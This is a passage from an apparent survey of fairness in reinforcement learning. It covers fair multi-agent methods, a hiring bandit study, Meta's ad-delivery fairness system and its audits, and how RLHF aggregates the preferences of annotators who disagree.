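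The same group then compared fair agents with stronger total-reward learners. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built on trust-region methods, which keep each change to a policy small enough to guarantee an improvement. The agents update one after another in random order, and each takes the earlier changes into account. An action's value to the team is

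$$A_F = \sum_j \frac{A_j}{(\nu + V_j)^{\alpha}},$$

where $A_j$ is how much better the action is for agent $j$ than its usual behavior, $V_j$ is that agent's expected return, α is the parameter of alpha-fairness and ν is a small constant.

Suppose an action gains 3 for an agent whose expected return is 4 and loses 1 for an agent whose expected return is 1. If we leave out ν, the total at α = 0 is 3 − 1 = 2, so the team learns to take the action more often. At α = 0.5 the total is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is still positive. At α = 1 it is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the team learns to avoid the action.

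Xu and colleagues proved that the fair objective never falls from one update to the next, and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's score by changing its policy alone. The team can still get stuck with poor policies that two agents would have to change together. The proof requires positive rewards and a full view of the state, and the deep-learning versions only approximate the procedure it covers.

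On CleanUp, the new algorithms picked barely more apples than the stronger total-reward learners, and the group's earlier fair method seemed to do better than the new ones. The threefold gain in the first paper is therefore a poor estimate of what fairness adds when the competing algorithm works well. The more dependable finding is that a higher α generally made the shares more equal. Above α = 1, however, training became unstable because the team's direction depended almost entirely on its worst learner. Xu and colleagues suggest smaller updates as a partial remedy.

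### Searching trained teams for unfair episodes

All of these studies report averages, and an average can hide episodes in which one agent gets almost nothing. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) presents a program that looks for such episodes in a trained team. The program counts an episode as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' rewards is at or below 0.67 or 0.80, depending on the game.

FairTest first runs the team from many random starting points. A classifier predicts which episodes are likely to be unfair, and a second score identifies those in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions, since a small disturbance could change what they do. Over several generations, the program keeps the most promising episodes and varies them. It may shift the agents' positions and speeds partway through an episode and let the team continue, or join the beginning of one episode to the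 end of another at a point where the team was in an equivalent situation. It counts an episode only after a real run confirms the failure.

Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents in games that involved covering landmarks, gathering food and chasing prey. The table gives the average number of failures for teams whose agents learned independently.

| Game | Random testing | Strongest rival method | FairTest |
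|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Food | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Prey | 883 | 883 | 4,523 |

Every method was supposed to use 18,000 episodes, but FairTest found more than 18,000 failures in the food game. Each of its three rounds starts with 7,500 random episodes, and these 22,500 episodes seem to fall outside the budget. If the other methods had also been allowed a total of 40,500 episodes and had kept finding failures at the same rate, FairTest would still find the most failures in the food and prey games, but the strongest of the other methods would find more in the landmark game.

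The random tests may be the more important result, because unfair episodes were common in the food game even without a targeted search. About 26% of the random tests in that game were failures, and the threshold for failure corresponds to one agent getting nothing while the other two share equally. FairTest's own counts don't measure how often failures would occur in use, because the program deliberately creates situations that the team might never reach.

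A failed fairness check also doesn't always mean that an agent was treated unfairly. In the prey game, an agent's reward is minus its distance from the prey. Total distances of 1, 1 and 5 give an index of 0.60, which fails the check even though all three agents stayed close. Distances of 100, 100 and 140 give 0.97, even though all three agents were much farther away. An agent that does badly in one episode may also do well in the next, but the program judges each episode separately.

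Wang and Xie tested only teams trained for reward. The obvious next experiment is to run the same search on teams trained with FEN, Fair-PPO or a welfare function, and see how many failures remain.

### When somebody wants an unfair result

Reuel and Ma listed adversarial settings among the open problems in 2024. FairTest closes a small part of that gap by showing how to find situations in which a team fails by accident, but it has no attacker trying to make the team unfair. Wang and Xie review many studies of attacks that tamper with what agents observe, do or tell each other, or that add a hostile agent to the team. These studies measure whether the team still completes its task, so a team could pass every such test while an attacker shifts all the losses onto one member.

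Several of the methods above look easy to exploit. GIFF relies on agents to report their Q-values honestly. In the example with two drivers, the second driver gets the trip at β = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, but the first driver would get it by claiming that it is worth 6 instead of 3. The arbitrator's record of past earnings would count against the first driver later, but a driver who exaggerates every time might stay ahead. In FEN, an agent that passes on a false figure can distort its neighbors' estimate of the average, and they may then give way to an agent that is already ahead.

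No method in this section includes a defense against such behavior, and no experiment measures how much damage it would do. Wang and Xie suggest retraining on the failures they find, but leave this to future work. Retraining might make a team more robust to accidents, but it would help less against an attacker who can adapt to the retrained team.

### From simulated agents to people

The studies share few tests and even fewer measures, so nobody can rank the methods by their published results.

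| Study or method | Test | Agents | Measure of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Job Scheduling | 4 | Minimum Reallocation of Excess |
| GIFF | Manhattan ridesharing | 1,000 vehicles | Variance in service and trips |
| Fair-PPO | Allelopathic Harvest | Two groups, half of each slower | Gap in reward |
| Proportional fairness | CleanUp | 7 | Gini index |
| FairTest | Landmarks, food, prey | 3 | Jain's index |

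Comparisons between methods can be unreliable even on a shared test, because results for an older method depend on how carefully later researchers tune it, as the weak total-reward team in CleanUp shows. A common set of games would help only if researchers also reported each agent's return, so that others could calculate the measure they prefer.

Apart from the ridesharing test, the experiments use small grids or game fields with a handful of agents. These agents also represent people only crudely. An agent that moves every second turn represents an impairment, but it can't ask for help, and nobody has asked people with impairments whether an equal number of berries is what they are owed. Simulated agents follow whatever objective the researchers give them, but a driver who keeps losing trips for the sake of fairness can log off or move to a rival service. The remaining drivers would then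 face a different market from the one in which the method was tested.

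## Tests on real records and in deployed systems

Tests on records of real people are closer to practice than simulations, but the records contain only the results of decisions someone actually made. A deployed system also shows how people respond. Two cases have enough published detail to examine closely: a test on a large company's job applications, and the system that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built to deliver housing advertisements more evenly.

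### Giving uncertain applicants a chance

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and one in ten interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

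Li and colleagues treated the choice of whom to interview as a contextual bandit. They compared the recruiters with two algorithms, both trained on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested on later ones. The supervised-learning algorithm picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance $\hat p(x)$ that the company would hire them after an interview. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat p(x) + 1.96\, B(x).$$

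$B(x)$ measures how unusual an applicant's profile $x$ is compared with the interviewees the algorithm has learned from. Suppose the profile had only one feature, a theater degree, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees held that degree. The bonus would add 27 percentage points to a theater graduate's score and 1.4 to anyone else's. If 500 of 10,000 past interviewees were theater graduates, the bonus for a theater graduate would fall to 8.5 points. Real profiles have many features, and in the main test these included race and gender.

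| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Women | Share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose applicants the company was much more likely to hire, but only the exploring one increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though its formula contains no fairness constraint. The two algorithms started the test period with identical predictions, so at first they differed only in the bonus that the exploring one added to applicants' scores. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, but when about 6% of applicants get an interview, a small difference in scores can change who is selected.

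Exploration doesn't guarantee diversity. In simulations where minority applicants became less likely to succeed, the algorithm selected far fewer of them. The exploration bonus also breaks Joseph and colleagues' rule of meritocratic fairness, because it favors people for whom the algorithm's predictions are less certain.

Li and colleagues also tried supervised learning with a quota, and only about 10% of the applicants it selected would have been hired. But the quota was unusually rigid because interviewees had to match the makeup of the applicant pool within every batch of 100 applicants, which left only about six interviews to divide up. A company that could meet its quota over a whole year would have more freedom to wait for strong candidates.

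### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The algorithms chose many applicants whom the recruiters had rejected, so nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The first comparison covered only applicants the company interviewed. Those with high scores from either algorithm were hired more often, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have screened out the weakest applicants before the interviews.

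The second method, which produced the hiring rates in the table, gives more weight to interviewees whose profiles recruiters rarely choose. If recruiters choose to interview 5% of applicants with a certain profile, each of those interviewees counts as 20 applicants. The method works only if recruiters did not notice anything important that is missing from the data. That is plausible here, because they never met the applicants and the company's software reduced résumés to standard fields. However, recruiters could see which university someone attended, while the algorithms had only broad categories such as the university's rank.

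The third method uses the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the few people whom strict screeners let through should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among borderline applicants, who would get an interview only from a lenient screener, those with high exploring scores got jobs more often and were more often Black or Hispanic. This is the most convincing of the three tests, but it supports using the algorithm for borderline cases, not replacing the recruiters.

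The share of 24.3% may also be higher than a live system would produce, because the algorithm could learn only from applicants whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. If it picked 50 theater graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received only five results. It therefore stayed more uncertain about theater graduates than a live system would, and kept giving them larger bonuses. Li and colleagues found no decline in the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees over 16 months, but either slow learning or good interview results could explain this.

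A higher hiring rate means fewer wasted interviews, but not necessarily better employees. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had job-performance ratings. Interviewers' biases could also affect whom the company hires, and an algorithm that predicts their decisions would learn those biases.

### How Meta adjusts housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms used race, sex and other protected traits to decide who saw housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's case page, Meta had to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company had voluntarily extended it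 to employment and credit ads by October.

"Variance" here means the difference in demographic makeup between the people who could see an ad and those who do. Meta counts impressions, and each showing of an ad to a person is one impression. Suppose women in an ad's target audience receive 50% of that audience's impressions from all ads, but 60% of the impressions from this ad. The variance is 10%, because a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

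Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the system reduces this gap. Ads compete for each free space in an automatic auction, and the VRS changes a housing ad's bid:

$$\text{total bid} = m \times \text{advertiser's bid} + \text{quality bid}.$$

A controller trained by RL decides whether to raise or lower the multiplier $m$ for the person about to see an ad. Its inputs are a numerical summary of that person's activity and a list of the groups the ad has reached too little or too much so far. One controller handles gender and another handles race. If they disagree, the system does not raise $m$.

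During training, the reward for a batch of impressions is the number that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. If women are underserved and receive seven of ten impressions, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4. The learner receives only this total, with random noise added for privacy, and a neural network estimates how much each impression contributed. The controller never receives anyone's race or gender, but because each impression counts as +1 or −1 depending on the person's group, the network in effect learns to predict group membership from people's activity.

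Timmaraju and colleagues compare the task to a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL, because one adjustment does not affect who appears next. They trained the controller on random choices in a simulator and then fixed its policy. The system does not account for how seeing a housing ad might change someone's later life, so its success provides little evidence about methods for long-term fairness.

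In a two-week test on Meta's live ad system, the VRS reduced the share of ads with variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. The simulator had predicted 92% and 68%. A version that could only raise bids achieved reductions of 54% and 30%, so a large part of the improvement came from making ads less likely to reach overserved groups.

### Targets, audits and what happened next

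The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the share of housing ads that must stay within certain limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance limit | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
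| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed as reviewer and the Justice Department accepted, tested Meta's methods on synthetic data and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the calculation but not the totals.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found three weaknesses in the targets. The targets count impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. They also give every ad the same weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most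 impressions uncorrected, although there is no evidence that it did so. Finally, Meta can meet the targets by "leveling down", or showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group without showing it to more people in the other.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with one ad in each pair labeled as a housing ad. They used ads for products such as golf and hair care because running a real housing ad without the label would break Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, it was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. But with the VRS, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six pairs of hair-care ads, both groups saw the ad less often with the VRS.

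The results on reach and cost are more reliable than those on variance. Meta does not publish the audience mix it aims for, so the auditors used the average mix across their own VRS ads as the baseline. Those ads would seem close to the baseline even if the system steered all of them toward the wrong mix. The audit therefore shows that the VRS makes delivery more uniform, but not that the resulting mix is right.

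The voluntary extension of the VRS to employment and credit ads seems to have had much less effect. Black users received 60–65% of impressions for the hair-care ad without the VRS, 43–44% when it carried a housing label, and 55–60% when it carried an employment or credit label. This part of the audit used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system less strictly where no legal target existed.

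Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost to advertisers, so fairer delivery did not require the losses seen under the VRS. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS covers only sex and race, not their combination. The government's complaint had also listed religion, disability, family status and national origin.

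Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) dates from January 2025. These records don't show whether Meta met its targets after 2024 or whether it still runs the system.

### Does practice lag behind theory?

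Meta's system shows that a company can run a learner with a fairness goal on a very large scale. It is unclear how many other companies do this. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using bandits to hire, but most firms disclose little about their algorithms. Besides the hiring study, Gajane and colleagues list two implementations aimed at social bias. One trained a learner to allocate vaccines, assuming that it could observe everyone's contacts and health. The other used RL to reduce racial differences in a face-recognition model. As the survey describes them, neither was tested in actual use.

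Kim and colleagues tested on data from an Indian maternal-health program, but they did not let a policy schedule real calls either. This evidence does not show that deployments are rare, since a charity or company may run a system that the fairness surveys miss.

Practice does lag behind theory on guarantees, since neither the hiring algorithm nor the VRS comes with a proof that it treats people fairly. But theory also misses conditions that deployed systems face. Satija and colleagues' algorithm needs to know each person's group, while Meta's controller has to learn from noisy totals. Most of the theory also leaves out parties like the advertisers, who bear much of the cost of Meta's system but don't choose its policy.

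### Missing data and legal limits

Meta does not store its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes using US census statistics. It assigns a user to a group when the estimated probability passes 50%. Guidehouse found the variance figures were sensitive to this cutoff. The method could also hide unfairness in housing ads. It may count a Black user with a common surname in a mostly white area as white, so an ad could appear balanced while reaching Black users mainly in areas where many Black people already live.

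Meta protects privacy by adding fresh noise to every batch of impressions, which makes measurement even harder. The relative error from this noise shrinks as batches accumulate, so ads with few impressions are the hardest to check. After 100 batches, the error has fallen to a tenth of its initial level, whereas adding noise once to the full count would have reduced it to a hundredth.

A company that does have the data may not be free to use it. Li and colleagues explain that US regulators look both for different treatment based on traits such as race and for large differences in success rates between groups. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from an algorithm's inputs addresses the first concern but can worsen the second. When Li and colleagues removed these traits from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of its interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters'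 9%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Without data on race, the algorithm no longer treated Asian applicants as a familiar group, so it gave them larger exploration bonuses for their less common jobs and degrees.

According to Oregon Realtors' *Fair Housing Compliance After the Guidance Reset* (2026), US rules on housing ads are also harder to interpret than they were a year earlier, after two deregulation orders in 2025. A developer who designs a system around one interpretation may have to revise the system when the guidance changes.

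### Experiments and explanations

Ideally, Li and colleagues would have assigned applicants at random to recruiters or algorithms. Such an experiment exposes some people to a process that may be worse for them, but the existing process already depended partly on chance. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. A trial limited to borderline applicants would add little arbitrariness by comparison, and it would produce real outcomes for people the company now rejects.

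Meta's live test was easier to justify because each decision concerned a single ad impression, but the comparison group still received the uneven delivery that the system was supposed to correct.

Exploration also makes rejections harder to justify to applicants. A recruiter could, in principle, tell an applicant how much of their score came from the prediction and how much from the bonus. For some Asian applicants, the true explanation would be that the company already had plenty of data on people like them. This reason doesn't reflect their ability, and they can't change it before applying again.

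Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the VRS changes their bids or costs. Ebadolahi wants companies to disclose these costs and to give independent auditors enough data to check the results. The people the system is meant to help know even less, because someone who never sees a housing ad doesn't know there was a decision to question.

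## Human feedback: combining the preferences of people who disagree

Meta could measure the reward for its ad controller directly, but developers who use RLHF must infer the reward from annotators' comparisons, and annotators often disagree. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to all the comparisons, so the fitting procedure resolves these disagreements without anyone choosing how.

### How a 66% preference becomes 99.9%

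Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.1. In the pooled comparisons, A wins

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this win rate into a lead in score:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 0.663.$$

In the optimal-policy formula, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the drift penalty τ is 0.1, the trained model's odds are

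$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{0.663/0.1} \approx 760.$$

It therefore gives A about 99.9% of the time, and the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers.

The reward model represents the pooled 66% accurately, so the last step causes most of the distortion. With τ = 1, the trained model would give A 66% of the time. The result also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gave A only 0.1% of the time, the trained model would give A 43% of the time, even with τ = 0.1.

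In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences practically disappear. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In their tests, the starting model often gave one of two responses nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer responses tend to be much less probable.

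Pooling people's comparisons can even favor the answer that benefits them less on average. Suppose 60% of users get a benefit of 0.3 from answer A and none from answer B, while 40% get a benefit of 1 from B and none from A. The average benefit is 0.18 for A and 0.4 for B. But a comparison records only which answer someone chose, not how much they benefited. If the chance of choosing A is σ(10 × (benefit from A − benefit from B)), the first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second almost never does. A then wins 57% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher than B.

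*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method achieves, which gives 2.2 in this example. It proves that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, where β is the factor that was 10 above. With β at 10, users could therefore get only about a fifth of the achievable benefit in the worst case. For standard RLHF, the worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, and a limit on drift can make it grow exponentially with β. These bounds don't show how often such cases occur.

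### The impossibility result

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. The proof assumes that the population consists of distinct groups, that each group's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with its own reward, that rewards are linear in a set of bounded features, and that there is enough data to remove sampling error.

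They measure the diversity of two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences. With two answers, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.8 in the first example. If $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the population, the pooled model's error about that group is the diversity times $1-\eta(u)$. In the example, the error is 0.56 for the minority (the pooled 66% versus its actual 10%) and 0.24 for the majority (66% versus 90%).

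The theorem concerns the alignment gap, which is how much worse the pooled policy is for a group than a policy trained for that group alone:

$$\text{Gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

Here λ, $L$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the features and the policy. With two groups, ε is their diversity. With more than two, ε measures how much farther group $u$ is from some group $j$ than any other group is from $j$, and the theorem applies only if ε is positive. The theorem may therefore not cover a group whose views lie between those of the others.

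The useful part of Chakraborty and colleagues' "impossibility" result is that pooling preferences serves a group worse the smaller and more unusual the group is. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different answers, so the remedy they propose also leaves a gap. The exact formula is less certain, because the proof outline squares the reward error but the printed bound contains ε(1 − η(u)) unsquared.

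### One reward model for each group

Their remedy first sorts annotators into groups with expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

The developer sets the number of groups and repeats the steps until the groups settle. RL then trains one policy for the worst-off group:

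$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

In practice, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, updates the policy to raise that group's reward, and checks again.

In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences were easy to satisfy together because a review can be both.

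The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. In the first pair, a single reward model's accuracy on group B's choices fell from 70% when the groups were the same size to 42% when group A was ten times as large. The next table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that beat the base model's (A / B).

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
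|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, A ten times as large | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min raised group B's results by 10 to 15 points over a single reward model trained on the most unequal groups, without lowering group A's. But the max-min reward models seem to have been trained on equal groups. Compared with a single reward model also trained on equal groups, B's gain is only 2 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts, chance alone could shift each figure by about 7 points.

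All the groups were synthetic. The preferences came from a sentiment classifier and a length count in the small test, and from GPT-4 simulating annotators in the large one. Expectation-maximization assigned every simulated user to the correct group by the fourth round, but real people's preferences don't follow one of two fixed rules.

### When a small group decides for everyone

Max-min ignores group size. In the first example, it gives A half the time, whether the minority is 30% of people or 1%. It can also give a small, dissatisfied group complete control. Suppose 1% of users score A at −10 and B at −8, while everyone else scores A at 2 and B at 0. The small group is always the worst off, so the policy nearly always gives B, although 99% of users prefer A.

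These comparisons between groups also depend on the zero point of each group's scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not determine. Suppose both groups in the first example give their preferred answer a score of 1.1 and the other answer −1.1. If the developer adds 1.1 to both of the majority's scores, the predicted choices stay the same, but max-min now gives A only a quarter of the time. A developer who uses max-min therefore has to justify the zero point as well as the rule.

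*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that methods that divide people into groups typically need those groups to be stable and coherent, but people's preferences shift and their group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary. Grouping people by demographic labels may not solve this. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how far people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation agreed about which chatbot answers were toxic. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

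A small group also supplies little data for its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test and found that max-min brought the minority's results near the majority's only once the minority reached about 20%. Its alternative method uses the whole dataset to learn features common to all groups, then learns how much each group cares about each feature. With a 1% minority, this raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true rewards. In a test on math problems, the method helped minorities of up to 10% but did worse than ordinary max-min at 15% and 20%. These groups were simulated too.

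### Welfare functions over known parties

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) assume that each comparison is labeled with the party that made it, so they don't have to discover the groups. In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for half the population, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the other half. When the comparisons are pooled, every pair is tied, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With one reward model per party, maximizing either the product or the minimum of the parties' rewards selects B, which gives each party 0.5. A coin toss between A and C would also give each party 0.5 on average, but this part of their theory covers only deterministic policies.

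Their method estimates the parties' rewards jointly and then judges each policy by the least favorable rewards that fit the data. With $n$ comparisons per party, $M$ parties, $d$ features and $r$ underlying dimensions of taste, the error in a party's estimated reward is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Fitting each party separately would put roughly $d$ in place of the terms in the brackets. If we ignore constants, sharing data therefore improves the bound only when $M$ exceeds about $r^2 \log d$. With 4,096 features and five dimensions of taste, that takes around 200 parties.

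Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep them all positive, and they acknowledge that the choice of constant can change which policy is best. For example, rewards of 1 and 9 have a lower product than rewards of 4 and 4, but a higher one after 10 is added to each reward. As the constant grows, maximizing the product becomes nearly the same as maximizing the total, so a large constant can remove most of the preference for equal rewards.

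### Voting rules

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, offers another way to compare methods. Standard RLHF already corresponds to a voting rule. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this is the order of the answers' average win rates against the others.

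*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry model can violate majority preferences, even when every pair of answers is compared equally often. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the model ranks B first even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. That isn't obviously unfair, since B is nobody's last choice. A more serious problem is that when the reward must be linear in a set of features, the model can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers to it.

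*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a procedure for building rewards that respect unanimous preferences and several majority requirements. These requirements do not help the minority in the first example, where A would still rank first.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the Borda rule also rewards dishonesty. In the example with three answers, the 60% who like A best could falsely report that they prefer C to B. B's win rate would then fall to 40%, and A would come first.

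Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal-sized groups rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the scores and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In this example, that policy would give each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. But with only two answers and no drift penalty, it gives the majority's choice every time, so it doesn't protect a minority either.

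In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that reproduce different voting rules, which lets developers choose the rule explicitly. However, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that developers rarely use social choice mechanisms in RLHF.

### Separate answers, or a mixture

If each group in the first example had its own model, almost everyone could get the answer they prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach partly because the harm from pooling preferences adds up. A user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects.

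Training a full model for every person would be expensive, so many methods learn a compact description of each user, which still requires data about that user. Personalization also can't settle cases where people must share one answer, such as a public notice, or where one user's preferred answer harms someone else. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that no preference can override, with room for differences above it, though someone would still have to decide what that standard contains.

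Xiao and colleagues keep one model but try to preserve the spread of views. They replace the drift penalty with a bonus for varied responses:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The best policy then gives each response in proportion to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which in the first example means A 66% of the time and B 34%. Applying the bonus directly made one small model produce unreadable text, because the bonus also rewarded variety among meaningless responses. A revised version limits the bonus to responses that are likely enough under the starting model. In tests on two models, this version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% compared with standard RLHF. However, it may do little for views that rarely appear in the starting model's responses.

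Matching the spread also gives fewer people the answer their group prefers. In the example, 56% of users would get it on a given occasion, compared with 70% if the model always gave A. How much this matters depends on how people feel about the other answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the possibility that people find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice between two can't show.

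Some reward models represent disagreement by giving each response a range of scores instead of a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels because comparisons alone do not determine both the average score and its spread.

### Disagreement as error

In their statistical review, Liu and colleagues ask whether RLHF should estimate an average of everyone's preferences, those of a subgroup, those of one person, or a combination that is robust to differences. They also ask when sparse and conflicting comparisons contain enough information to estimate the chosen target.

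A common model they describe assumes one true reward and gives each annotator a reliability $\beta$:

$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big).$$

This makes sense if some annotators are careless, but it can silence people who sincerely disagree. In the first example, the model fits perfectly if the majority has β = 1 and the minority has β = −1. It then treats every minority vote for B as evidence for A, and A's lead rises from 0.66 to 2.2.

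Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, also assume one ideal judge. They let each of $M$ sources deviate from that judge's choice probabilities by at most ω in total over $K$ episodes. Their algorithm's regret grows as

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

up to constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Over 10,000 episodes with ω = 20, increasing the number of sources from 1 to 100 reduces this expression from 120 to 30. More sources can never reduce it below 20. Simply pooling the labels can produce regret of the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or 2,000.

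The guarantee is useful when the sources' errors are small or fade over time. If the ideal judge agreed with the majority in the first example, the minority would deviate by 0.8 in every episode, so ω would grow in proportion to $K$ and the bound would no longer guarantee that the learner improves. The theory also does not help decide whether the majority should be the standard.

### Tests of separation and of real disagreement

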